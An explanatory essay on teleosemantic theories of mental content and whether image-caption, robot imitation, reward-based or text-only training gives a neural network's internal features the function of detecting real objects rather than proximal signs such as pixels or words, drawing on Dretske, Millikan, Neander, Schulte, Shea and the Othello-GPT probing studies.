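# Can multimodal, robotic and reward-based training give AI systems functions to detect objects in the world?

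## What is the difference between detecting an object and detecting a sign of it?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed its best-known versions from the 1980s on. In all of them, what a state stands for depends on functions that come from a history of selection or learning. For example, a state in a frog's brain stands for prey, roughly, because it helped earlier frogs catch prey and leave more offspring. Philosophers built these theories for animals and now apply them to neural networks, which acquire their internal states in training. A language model that learns only to predict text may have states whose functions concern only text, and not the objects the text describes. It is an open question whether training with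 photographs, robot demonstrations or rewards for results changes that. The question is only about representation, so a yes would not show that a system is conscious or understands anything.

A robot faces a mug on a table. Light reflected by the mug reaches a camera, which turns it into a grid of numbers, the pixel values. A neural network computes further numbers from these, layer by layer. One pattern in these further numbers, labelled F, is strong when a mug is in view and close to zero otherwise. When F becomes active, one version of the system writes the caption "a mug on a table", and another closes a gripper around the handle.

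F is fictional, but it has real counterparts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a robot policy, the network that chooses a robot's movements. At every step, the policy receives the current camera image and a fixed written instruction. Each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every patch of the image and every word. Each number mixes parts of many quantities, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the vector using a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. F could be one of those directions.

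### Content, error and function

The content of an internal state is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is accurate. If a state F has the content *there is a mug*, then its activation is accurate when there is a mug and a misrepresentation when there is none. Many philosophers think the capacity to misrepresent is essential to representing anything at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains.

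If F represents whatever causes it, then it can never be wrong. If a sugar bowl causes F one day, the sugar bowl is one of F's causes, so F represents *a mug or a sugar bowl* and its response to the sugar bowl is correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Teleosemantic theorists answer it with functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts persisted in evolution because of the pumping. Pumping is the heart's selected function, the effect that explains why the trait is there, and the noise is a by-product. A thing can have such a function and fail to perform it: a damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. If F has the function of responding to mugs, its response to the sugar bowl is a failure of the same kind, and there is room for error again. (Whether training gives a network functions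 in this sense is itself in dispute.)

### The distality problem

The mug affects F through a chain of causes: reflected light, then pixel values, then activity in the early layers. Causes far back in the chain, such as the mug, are called distal, and those close to F, such as the pixel values, are called proximal. F responds to the mug only by responding to the causes in between, so it responds to all of them. The distality problem is to explain why F should stand for the mug and not for the pixels. The chain also runs back beyond the mug to the person who put it on the table, so a solution must also explain why F doesn't stand for that person.

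People can represent distal things. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, not a pattern of firing in the retina. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would not walk over to sit on it. But an appeal to selected functions does not by itself explain why the representation is of the distal object. Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets, which steer it down towards sediment that is low in oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby makes the bacterium swim up instead, which kills it. The magnets have misfired if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection for one function was also selection for the other, because the bacterium had no other route to the sediment. The same ambiguity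 applies to whether F detects mugs or pixels. Several remedies have been proposed, most of which appeal to the variety of routes by which a system can arrive at the same state.

### Why counting does not help

Correlation data doesn't settle whether F represents mugs or a sign of them, because the sign may correlate better with F. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 activations of F and checks what was there each time. In this invented example, a mug was present in 9,500 cases (95%), while mug-like pixels, meaning a pattern of the sort that mugs usually produce, were present in 9,990 (99.9%). If F represents its best correlate, it represents mug-like pixels. At least 490 activations that looked like errors, set off by things such as posters of mugs, would then be correct.

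Splitting "mug-like pixels" into more specific views doesn't rule them out on frequency alone. The category arguably lumps together very different images, and if we split it into fifty views, such as the handle to the left, the mug from above, or the mug half in shadow, perhaps no single view occurs in more than 5% of the activations. A mug is present in 95%, more often than any one view. But at least one of the views occurs in 99.9%, so the disjunction "this view or that view or the next" remains a candidate.

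Other statistics favour the pixels more firmly. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine causal chains in which each cause raises the probability of its effects and the proximal cause *screens off* the distal one. For F this means that once one knows whether the mug-like pixels are there, news about the mug makes no further difference to F's probability. Under those conditions

P(F | mug) − P(F) = k × [P(F | pixels) − P(F)], where k = [P(pixels | mug) − P(pixels)] / [1 − P(pixels)].

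The factor k is below 1 unless a mug guarantees mug-like pixels. Suppose such pixels appear in 10% of all images and in 82% of those taken with a mug in front of the camera, because something hides the mug in the rest. Then k is (0.82 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.8, so the mug raises F's probability by four fifths as much as the pixels do. Roche and Sober prove similar results for two other measures. The correlation coefficient is always higher for the proximal cause, here the pixels, and mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is never lower for it.

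They also test eight theories in which content depends only on probabilities and causes, and 240 combinations of these theories. Some solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none solves both. Another theory, which uses an unusual measure that squares the probabilities, passes both tests but fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that the difficulty arises for brains as well as cameras. A brain region that responds to faces will normally depend even more closely on earlier activity in the visual pathway, so a theory that picks the strongest dependence would imply that the region represents other neurons rather than faces.

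If an artificial network always computes the same result from the same input, then for a given instruction, F turns on exactly when the pixels form one of the images in a fixed set, the set of all images that turn F on. The presence of a mug therefore cannot correlate with F better than this condition on pixels does.

### A different question about the mug

People who agree that F is about the thing on the table may still disagree about whether F represents it *as* a mug, a drinking vessel, a cylinder with a handle, or something to grasp. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* calls this the vertical problem and the distality problem the horizontal one. Its example is a group of cells in the toad's midbrain that become active when a worm passes. Neander took them to represent a small elongated object moving along its longest axis, while others think they represent an edible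 snack, or simply a worm. All of them assume that the cells are about the thing out in the world and not about the toad's retina, and the distality problem is whether that assumption is justified.

Similarly, F could have a distal detection function, meaning that it was selected for responding to something at the far end of the causal chain, even if nobody can say whether that thing is a mug or a graspable cylinder.

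### What depends on the answer

Suppose the robot faces a life-size poster of a mug. F becomes active and the gripper closes on air. If F represents mugs, then F was wrong and the rest of the network responded correctly to it. If F represents mug-like pixels, then F was right and the error came later, in the step from those pixels to a grasp. The robot fails in the same way in both cases, so we can't say which part of the network made the error until we settle what F represents.

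The same gap appears in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside. Researchers use its central term, "feature", in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses that range from single neurons to directions, elements of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and parts of circuits, all of which are items inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers also use the word for properties of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. Calling a vehicle "the mug feature" is harmless if the name is only a nickname, but claiming that the vehicle represents mugs requires an argument.

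Experiments on the network do not automatically show whether a feature F represents the mug or the pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, sensibly holds that if a feature corresponds to a concept, then strengthening or suppressing it should change the behaviour associated with that concept. If the gripper stays open when F is suppressed, that is good evidence that F drives the grasp. But the experimenter has changed only F, which is downstream of both the mug and the pixels, so the result would be the same whichever of them F represented.

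*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives a text-only example of a related problem in its title. A feature labeled "coffee" that also responds to coffins may be mistakenly signaling coffee, or it may be correctly detecting something the two words share, perhaps their first four letters. Landau and Keren (2026) raise the worry on a larger scale in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Some researchers have found that the internal states of different large models become more alike as the models improve, and have taken this as a sign that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between models cannot establish what any of their states represent.

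### Four ways to train a network

On a teleosemantic theory, whether F has the function of detecting an object or a sign of it depends on how F came to be there. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, in small steps that improve a score. The score is based on a comparison, and different kinds of training compare different things.

Next-token prediction is the basic training method for large language models. The network receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares this prediction with the token that actually comes next, then makes that token more probable in that context. Because the prediction is compared only with text, "mug" is the right answer after "she poured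 the coffee into her" if the document continues with "mug", even if the passage is fiction or she really poured the coffee into something else.

Training on captioned images adds input from cameras. In its contrastive form, one encoder turns images into vectors and another does the same for captions. Training makes the vectors more similar when an image and caption were recorded as a pair, and less similar when they were not. In another form, the network writes a caption, and the learning signal compares it with the recorded one. Most photographs of mugs were taken of real mugs, but the learning signal in both forms is computed only from pixels and words. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with pixel input still needs the right learning history if its states are to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels.

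In imitation learning, a person steers a robot arm through a task, such as lifting the mug, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The policy then receives the recorded images and outputs its own movements, and the learning signal depends on how closely these match what the demonstrator did at the same moment. Many vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements, learn largely this way. In the basic version, the policy's movements aren't tried out during training, so a different grasp counts as a deviation even if it would have lifted the mug just as well, while a grasp that would have missed by a centimetre may count as nearly right.

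Training with an outcome reward does not require a recorded answer to copy. The system acts, and a success detector scores the result it registers against the goal. The detector may be a sensor in the gripper, a program, another trained model or a person. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. If a gripper closes on a poster of a mug, it lifts nothing, and a working detector gives it no reward. The presence or absence of a real mug can therefore affect training through the result of the action as well as through the input images. But this effect depends on the detector, which itself responds to proximal signs.

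## What kind of history gives an internal state a distal function?

On most teleosemantic theories, F has the function of detecting mugs if something about mugs, and not just about pixels, explains why past selection or learning produced F or kept it. Proponents disagree about which parts of this history matter. Some focus on the ways in which an object has affected F, and others on what happened when the system acted on the object. The disagreement matters in practice for trained networks because one training run may contain a million varied photographs and no actions, while another contains real grasps of a single mug under a single lamp.

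### From one route to any number of routes

Dretske's 1986 paper *Misrepresentation* gives an answer, starting with creatures in which he thought no history gave an internal state a distal function. The magnetic bacterium has only one way of finding water low in oxygen, and a worm with a patch of light-sensitive cells under its skin has only one way of detecting light. In such a creature, whenever the distal thing produced the state, the proximal sign produced it too. Dretske saw "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level" (quoted in Garson).

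Kangaroo rats, which are small desert rodents, can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Suppose that one internal state, R, makes the rat leap away, and that either a snake-shaped pattern on the retina or a rattle in the ear is enough to trigger R. If R represented the retinal pattern, it would be in error whenever a rattle triggered it in the dark, even though the rat had detected a snake. Likewise, if R represented the rattle, it would be in error when the rat saw a silent snake in daylight. The snake causes both signs, so it is a better candidate for what R represents than either sign.

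A critic can still combine the proximal signs into one condition, "snake-shaped pattern or rattle", which covers every activation of R so far. Dretske's reply depends on the rat's ability to learn. After a few encounters, the rat may come to associate a smell with snakes, so that the smell alone activates R. The smell must then be added to the list, as must a certain rustle in dry leaves if the rat learns to recognise that too. The snake fits R throughout this learning. The list of cues is finite at any moment, but no finite list fits R over time, because nothing limits which cues the rat may learn to use next.

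Dretske concluded that the snake is the only content of R that stays the same over time. Garson objects that this wording suggests R also has a second content, the current list of cues. On a teleosemantic theory, a state's content depends on its function, and no mechanism in the species has the function of producing R in response to a particular list. The rat has a mechanism for producing R in response to whatever cues the rat learns to use. Garson therefore argues that a finite list is never R's content, even for one rat at one time.

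But "whatever cues its learning recruits" still only describes cues, and we need to know what the learning itself is for. Suppose an experimenter plays recorded rattles whenever there is peppermint in the air, with no snake nearby, and the rat starts to leap away from peppermint. It recruited the new cue because peppermint went together with an old one. To call this a mistake, we need some reason to think that the rat's learning has the function of finding signs of snakes and not merely signs of rattles. A plausible reason is that snakes, not rattles, killed the ancestors that failed to learn. For F, the reason would have to come from training.

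Other philosophers have doubted Dretske's solution on related grounds. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that appealing to learning and to a meaning that stays constant over time fails to make misrepresentation possible. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds that theories that ground content in the past have persistent trouble giving a state a definite content while leaving room for it to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the simpler objection that if only creatures that learn new cues can misrepresent, then innate perceptual systems represent nothing. Dretske appears to have dropped this as a general requirement by 1988.

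A training history can meet the first part of Dretske's answer, several routes to F, more easily than the second, open-ended recruitment of new cues. Dretske counted different signs within one sense as well as different senses, so a camera-only network already has several routes if a handle, a rim or a familiar outline can each activate F. Training can keep attaching new cues to F for as long as it runs, but once the parameters stop changing, the set of images that activate F is fixed, even if nobody could list them all. On a strict reading of Dretske, such a network lacks what the rat has. A looser reading would require only that the process that produced F was open-ended.

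### Same object, different images

Neander's solution requires neither extra routes nor learning. In her theory, perceptual systems have *response functions*: selection favoured the toad's visual system for entering a certain state in response to small, elongated, moving things. Selection also favoured its responses to patterns of light on the retina, but only as a means of responding to those things. Neander also describes this asymmetry in terms of information. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not vice versa, and when two candidates stand in this relation, the content is the more distal one. Peter Schulte objected in 2018 that the rule can make content too distal. If insects turned red whenever they ate potassium, and toads snapped only at red insects because toads need potassium, then responding to red would be a means of responding to potassium. The toad's state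 would therefore represent a potassium-rich snack, although Neander wanted perceptual content to stop at the visible surface. A more basic difficulty for F is that the rule applies only if training favoured a response to mugs, with pixels as the means, and whether training did so is the question at issue.

Schulte keeps Neander's response functions and adds a constancy mechanism, a process that produces the same internal state for the same distal property while the sensory input varies widely. For example, a sheet of white paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. In the toad, an object 1 cm high produces the same state from about 29 cm away, where its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field, as from about 2 cm away, where it covers 32 degrees. The object is present in all the normal cases but no single type of retinal pattern is, so Schulte concludes that the toad's visual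 system has the function of responding to the object and not to any particular pattern.

Schulte uses two further conditions to choose among the remaining candidates. The "naturalness" condition requires the content to be the most natural of the normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive, which rules out the long list of retinal patterns. When causes are equally natural, the "immediacy" condition selects the nearest. In the case of the red insects, redness and richness in potassium are equally natural, but redness is nearer, so the content is *there's a red speck*.

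A normal cause is a cause of the same type as those at work when the system acquired its function. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, points out that a capacity for constancy is therefore not enough. A species might have a visual system that could cope with all sorts of lighting, but ancestors that lived in such uniform conditions that an object of a given colour always sent the same light to the eye. The light was then as constant a cause as the object, and the unused capacity makes no difference. Balthazar calls this a minor problem, which Schulte could probably fix, but it gives a useful test for a trained network. If a robot learned with a fixed camera, one lamp, and a white mug always on the same spot, the same patch of pixels was present every time. Even if F later responded reliably to mugs from any side and in any light, that would not make its function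 distal on Schulte's theory as it stands.

Garson prefers Dretske's solution to Schulte's and gives three reasons:

- A constancy mechanism is one way of mapping many inputs onto one state, and Dretske had already appealed to such mappings in general. Schulte's version covers only mappings within a single sense, and Garson finds no argument for the restriction. (Schulte could answer that his theory is only about perception, but Garson counts generality as a virtue.)
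- The naturalness condition is ad hoc. It excludes disjunctive contents by stipulation, whereas Dretske only points to a fact about some animals, that they recruit new cues.
- The potassium case isn't about distality at all. Both candidates concern the insect, and the dispute is over which of its properties the toad represents, which is the vertical problem.

Garson would put Dretske's many-to-one mapping into Neander's theory and leave out the rest of Schulte's conditions. Schulte replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable, because it faces an empirical problem and a problem of changing response functions. Changing functions might be a worry because, if learning a smell gives the rat's state R something new that it is supposed to respond to, R's function changes from one week to the next, and even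 its response to peppermint may count as correct.

Garson's third point seems right, since what F represents the mug *as* is a separate question. The dispute about naturalness is harder to dismiss, because constancy alone does not rule out proximal contents.

### The brightest patch in view

Balthazar's main objection concerns how constancy works. If we ignore other factors, the amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface is the amount that falls on the surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects. The eye receives only this product, so a white object in dim light can send it exactly as much light as a grey object in bright light. Working out the surface's reflectance from the light is an inverse projection problem, which has no unique solution without further assumptions.

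According to one early theory of colour constancy, the visual system treats the brightest region in view as white and scales everything else relative to it. Balthazar applies this theory to two adjacent surfaces, A and B. A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and B is middle grey and reflects half.

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Resulting experience |
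|---|---|---|---|
| Even daylight | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A white, B middle grey |
| Half as bright | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A white, B middle grey |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B white, A greyer |

The first two rows show constancy, since A still looks white when the light from it falls from 6 to 3. But a proximal relation between patches of light also stays the same, because the light from A is the brightest in the array in both rows. This relation was present whenever a white surface produced the "white" state. It is therefore as constant a cause as the whiteness, and the visual system has just as much of a function to respond to it. In the third row, uneven lighting separates the relation from whiteness, and the state follows the relation.

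This is a toy example, but Balthazar argues that the strategy is general. A visual system achieves constancy by finding some feature of the input that stays the same when the object does, and more recent models differ mainly in which features they use. In a deterministic network there must always be such a feature, because every input that activates F belongs to the fixed set of images that turn F on, however varied the training was.

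Schulte could still argue that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest patch in view. Balthazar replies that "brightest" is a relation, not a disjunction, and that many philosophers count some relations, such as distance in space, as perfectly natural. In many materials, a surface's colour also depends on a relation, because it depends on which photons the electrons absorb, and an electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between two energy levels. If we instead treat the surface's tendency to reflect certain light as a single property, that property may be disjunctive, because many different physical structures produce it.

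This reply is less convincing for mugs than for whiteness. "The brightest patch" is a short description that mentions only light. Nobody can give a similar description of the images that activate a good mug detector. We can only say that they look like pictures of mugs, or run the network on them. This may show that the mug is the more natural cause, or only which things we have words for. A theory that rests the whole difference between distal and proximal on this judgement is weak. The consequences of using a state might explain the difference instead.

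### What happened when the system acted

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* argues that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating a condition in the world. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a lamp is on. An internal state that occurs when the lamp is on gradually comes to cause the pressing. The *triggering cause* of a press is the event that sets it off, in this case the lamp coming on. The *structuring cause* explains why that event leads to pressing and not to grooming or to nothing. (Turning a car's key triggers the engine, and the way the manufacturer built the car explains why turning the key has that effect.) Learning made the rat's internal state a cause of pressing because the state indicated that the lamp was on, which gave the state the function of indicating this.

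We can therefore ask whether training connected F to the gripper *because* F correlated with mugs. A state that happens to correlate with mugs but contributes nothing to what the network learned to do fails this test. Unlike the varied inputs in the earlier examples, the food also depended on the lamp itself rather than on the pattern of light on the rat's retina. A flash from another source could have produced the same pattern, but the lever would have delivered no food with the lamp off.

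Millikan bases her theory on how representations are used. A producer makes a representation, and a consumer responds to it. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the system that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. To find the content, we look at the past occasions when the consumer's success helped such consumers survive and spread, and ask what the representation had to correspond to for that success to come about in the usual way. For the frog, the answer is food. This rules out proximal candidates such as retinal images and reflected light, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, have never fed a frog.

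The correspondence doesn't have to be reliable. Dretske's definition of indication requires that, given suitable background conditions, the probability of the indicated condition is 1 when the state occurs. Millikan asks only that the two corresponded often enough for the consumer to benefit. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, other beavers dive for cover. The slap can mean danger even if many slaps are false alarms, because diving protects them when the danger is real. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of droneflies, harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose droneflies make up 60% of the bee-like insects around a predator, and that bees and droneflies are equally likely to activate its "bee" state. Then 60% of the activations are responses to droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián still take the state to represent bees, or something dangerous, because otherwise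 they couldn't explain why the predator leaves harmless food alone.

For the robot, imagine 1,000 attempts to grasp during training, all with F active. In 920 of them there was a mug, and in 80 there was only a poster of one. The gripper lifted something in 900 of the 920 attempts and in none of the 80. Mug-like pixels were present all 1,000 times, so they correlate with F better than mugs do. But if the 900 lifts are what strengthened the link from F to the gripper, then the mugs explain the strengthening, because pixels without a mug never led to a lift. The argument would hold even if the training had included no posters, since every lift would still have needed a mug. On this kind of theory, the robot with the bolted camera and the single white mug could therefore acquire a distal function after all. (This assumes that the training signal registered lifts and not just things that look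 like lifts.)

However, success depends on many conditions, and some of them would be strange as contents. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity to catch its prey. Several interpreters defend Millikan by replying that only conditions specific to the representation count, and oxygen was present whether or not the frog's state was active. Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu raises a harder problem. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, which the kimu may be unable to recognise, rather than redness. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would run to join the snorf if someone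 planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result. Since redness and the absence of snorf both lie outside the kimu's eyes, the story is an objection to which distal content Millikan chooses, but it doesn't challenge the claim that the content is distal.

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) develops an approach of this type that deals with learning in more detail. It starts from *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system achieves it from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely meets this standard, and one that responds only to temperature does not. An outcome is stabilised if producing it contributed directly to the evolutionary success of such systems, contributed through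 learning to the system's disposition to produce it, or helped an individual organism stay alive. Only the third of these conditions is restricted to organisms.

Learning from feedback is Shea's clearest case of a function that a single individual acquires. In one experiment, people reached quickly for a touchscreen, gaining 100 points for hitting a green circle and losing 100 for hitting a red one that overlapped it. They learned from the results to aim mostly at the part of the green circle outside the overlap. The outcome "touching the green circle" explains why they now reach as they do, and the explanation is complete without saying why people care about points. The feedback doesn't have to be good for the learner. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a task function, although the habit doesn't help it survive or reproduce.

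Any action has a chain of effects, and stabilisation picks out those that directly explain why the system repeats the action. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it reaches that way again, but only getting the grape does so directly. An internal state can get its content from a correlation that helps to explain how the system achieved such an outcome. Shea requires the correlation to play an "unmediated" role, meaning that it doesn't explain the success merely through some further correlation. F's correlation with mugs meets this requirement, but its correlation with mug-like pixels doesn't, because it helps to explain the robot's lifts only because such pixels usually come with mugs. A function of lifting mugs is also world-involving, since whether the robot fulfils it depends on the world outside its data.

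In classical conditioning, an animal learns to associate stimuli that occur together, without needing feedback on its behaviour. Shea thinks that until such an association guides behaviour, it has only the very general function of tracking something useful that correlates with patterns in the input. Infants can also learn to recognise a particular face without feedback, but the mechanism they use plausibly evolved for tracking people by their faces, so what it learns inherits a correspondingly specific function. Imitation counts as learning from feedback if smiles or food reward the copied behaviour. If someone simply copies what others do, feedback has not stabilised the behaviour in that person, though cultural evolution may have stabilised it in the group. A network that learns without acting would therefore have to get a specific distal function from the training procedure itself or from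 the people whose behaviour supplied the data.

Shea allows that task functions can come from design, so a robot built to lift mugs could have the function of lifting mugs. Shea's example is a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, behaviour that no feedback would stabilise. But a function of this kind depends on what the designers intended, so it can't explain where content comes from in the first place.

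### What to check in a training history

No theorist requires every condition in the table below, and a system can meet some without meeting others. The robot with one mug and one lamp may meet the last two conditions without having constancy. A network trained on images of mugs from every side may never have used them to guide action.

| Condition | What to look for | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
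| Several proximal routes | Different cues, in one sense or several, could each turn the state on | Dretske in 1986. Shea requires something similar, a range of inputs that lead to the same outcome |
| Constancy | The object produced the same state through widely varying input, during training and not only in later tests | Schulte, along with naturalness and immediacy |
| Open-ended recruitment | Learning could go on attaching new cues to the state, without a fixed list | Dretske in 1986, with Garson's support |
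| Retention because of the distal correlation | The state, or its effect on behaviour, persisted because the state went with the object | Dretske in 1988. Neander and Schulte require a selected response to the object, and Shea a correlation that explains success, where content rests on correlation |
| Success that depends on the distal condition | The system acted on the state, and results that depended on the object shaped what it learned | Millikan, and Shea for functions that come from feedback |

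## What can training on text alone confer?

Suppose a language model trained only on text has an internal state, G, that is strong whenever the text is about a mug. G corresponds to the robot's F, but the causal chain from mugs to G is longer. A mug affects a person, the person writes about it, and the words reach the network as tokens. People also write about mugs that never existed. Whether G has the function of responding to mugs, or only to words about mugs, depends on why training preserved it.

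### What next-token prediction rewards

The training signal is a number called the loss, which training tries to make small. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the network gave it on the basis of the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all positions. If the network gives "mug" a probability of 0.5 and the text does continue with "mug", that token adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

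Over many texts, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If "she poured the coffee into her" continues with "mug" in 60% of cases, "cup" in 30% and "lap" in 10%, a network that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.90 on the next word. One that gives "mug" 90%, "cup" 8% and "lap" 2% has a loss of 1.21, although it also gives "mug" the highest probability. If half the documents that name a saint's birthplace name the wrong town, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the careful documents from the careless ones, the network has the lowest loss when it gives the wrong town a probability of 50%.

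### What the whole system is for

One argument against distal functions in such a model starts from what the whole system is for. Designed and evolved systems have parts that carry information because that information helps the system do what it is for. So we can infer what a system's internal states probably represent by working out what information it would need for its purpose.

A chatbot that questions patients about their symptoms and recommends treatment succeeds only if the treatment suits the patient's actual condition. It would most likely achieve this by building up a record of the patient's symptoms, such as a red patch on the calf, and its advice will tend to go wrong when the record is wrong. The chatbot could therefore have states that represent rashes, even though it receives only typed messages. GPT-3, a pure language model from 2020, had the function of continuing a text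 in a likely way. This required information about words, so on this argument it could represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

GPT-3 also answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without any reference text. It could have done this by representing which sentences are common rather than by representing facts, because true sentences are often common. For example, a network can name the king who came before John by representing which sentences about English kings are frequent. This explanation also predicts that the network will repeat popular mistakes.

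People can use a language model to diagnose rashes. The argument accounts for this by distinguishing proper functions from expedient ones. An artefact's proper function is what its maker intended it to do, provided that the intention shaped how the maker built or modified it. An expedient function is a use that had no influence on the artefact's form, such as holding a door open with a dictionary. Only proper functions fix content, because content should explain behaviour that some earlier process shaped. A hospital that asks an unmodified language model about rashes gives it only an expedient function, but retraining the model to make better diagnoses may give it a proper one.

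This distinction is useful but does not settle the case of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns only to predict text. From the start, the engineers may have wanted a system that answers questions about the world, and chosen the data and network size accordingly. If that intention counts, the pretrained model already has a proper function that concerns more than text, but it doesn't if only the training signal counts. Even if the whole system's function concerns only text, it doesn't follow that the same is true of its parts, some of which might contribute to that function by tracking something else.

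### Text as a trace of the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the view that text-only models have distal content, and think that some parts of these models track something else. In the February 2026 version of their paper, a state has distal content only if it carries information about something in the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

They consider the information condition the easier one. People write under the influence of what they see and do, so text carries information about the world, and a network trained on text receives it indirectly, as people do through testimony. Most people can think about enriched uranium, for example, without ever having been near it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle here, because we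 often use words when the things they refer to are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. That hurdle is lower on a theory like Millikan's, which does not require a reliable correlation. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that indirect links are not unusual, but thinks the difficulty is explaining why the model's functions should concern particular things in the world.

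Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. The proximate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on text. Its ultimate functions are whatever broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a state of affairs accurately. They offer two arguments that training can select for the broader goals, one from pretraining and one from the later tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. (They doubt that matching images with captions does the same.)

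The word "ultimate" obscures a difference between pretraining and the animal cases. The toad's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to prey, whereas a pretrained network tracks the world, if it does so at all, as a means of predicting text. The network could still have a distal function, since pumping is the heart's function even though hearts pump as a means of delivering oxygen. But because of this difference, a defender of that view has to show that tracking the world itself, and not just something about the text, improved the predictions.

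### Why a predictor might track causes

The argument from pretraining relies on the idea that tracking the hidden causes of text takes less storage than memorising the text, because each situation can be described in many ways. As an invented example, suppose a body of text covers 1,000 situations and describes each in the same 500 ways. A network that memorised every description would need 500,000 entries. A network that inferred which situation a passage described, and separately learned the 500 ways of describing situations, would need about 1,500. It would also handle combinations of situation and wording that were absent from its training text.

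A network's predictions can be used to compress text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the network gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the compressed text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the best compression of data from a structured domain splits the problem up according to the causes that produced the data. Training thus pushes the network to develop states that track those causes.

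Even if this is right, it leaves open which causes the states track. A writer's decision to describe a mug affects the words of a passage whether or not there was a mug. Suppose that G improves the predictions in 1,000 passages, of which 600 describe real mugs and 400 come from novels. G helps in both groups because words like "sip" and "handle" become more likely once the text describes a mug. That explains why G was useful in all 1,000 passages, without reference to the real mugs. In the robot's 1,000 grasps, by contrast, every lift involved a real mug.

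Shea's requirement that a correlation explain success in an unmediated way leads to the same objection. G's correlation with mugs helps the network predict text only because mugs correlate with descriptions of mugs. Defenders of the view that training on text alone can confer functions to detect objects therefore need a case in which the hidden cause itself explains the predictions. Their best candidate comes from a board game.

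### A board that the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc from move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds which tile. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. It received only sequences of tile names, such as A4 or E6, with no information about the rules or the board.

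At its best, the network proposed legal moves 99.99% of the time. To test whether it had memorised sequences, the researchers withheld a quarter of the tree of possible games during training, then tested it on ordinary games, where it still scored 99.98%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table would have had no entries for the withheld games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that predict a given quantity from another network's activations. The probes recovered the state of the board. At first only non-linear probes seemed to work, but Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a simpler, linear code appears when each tile is labelled relative to the player to move, as mine, yours or empty. They also changed the code directly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one such intervention, in which the experimenters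 shifted the activations for an empty tile in the direction that represents the current player's discs. The network's predictions changed to fit a board with a disc on that tile.

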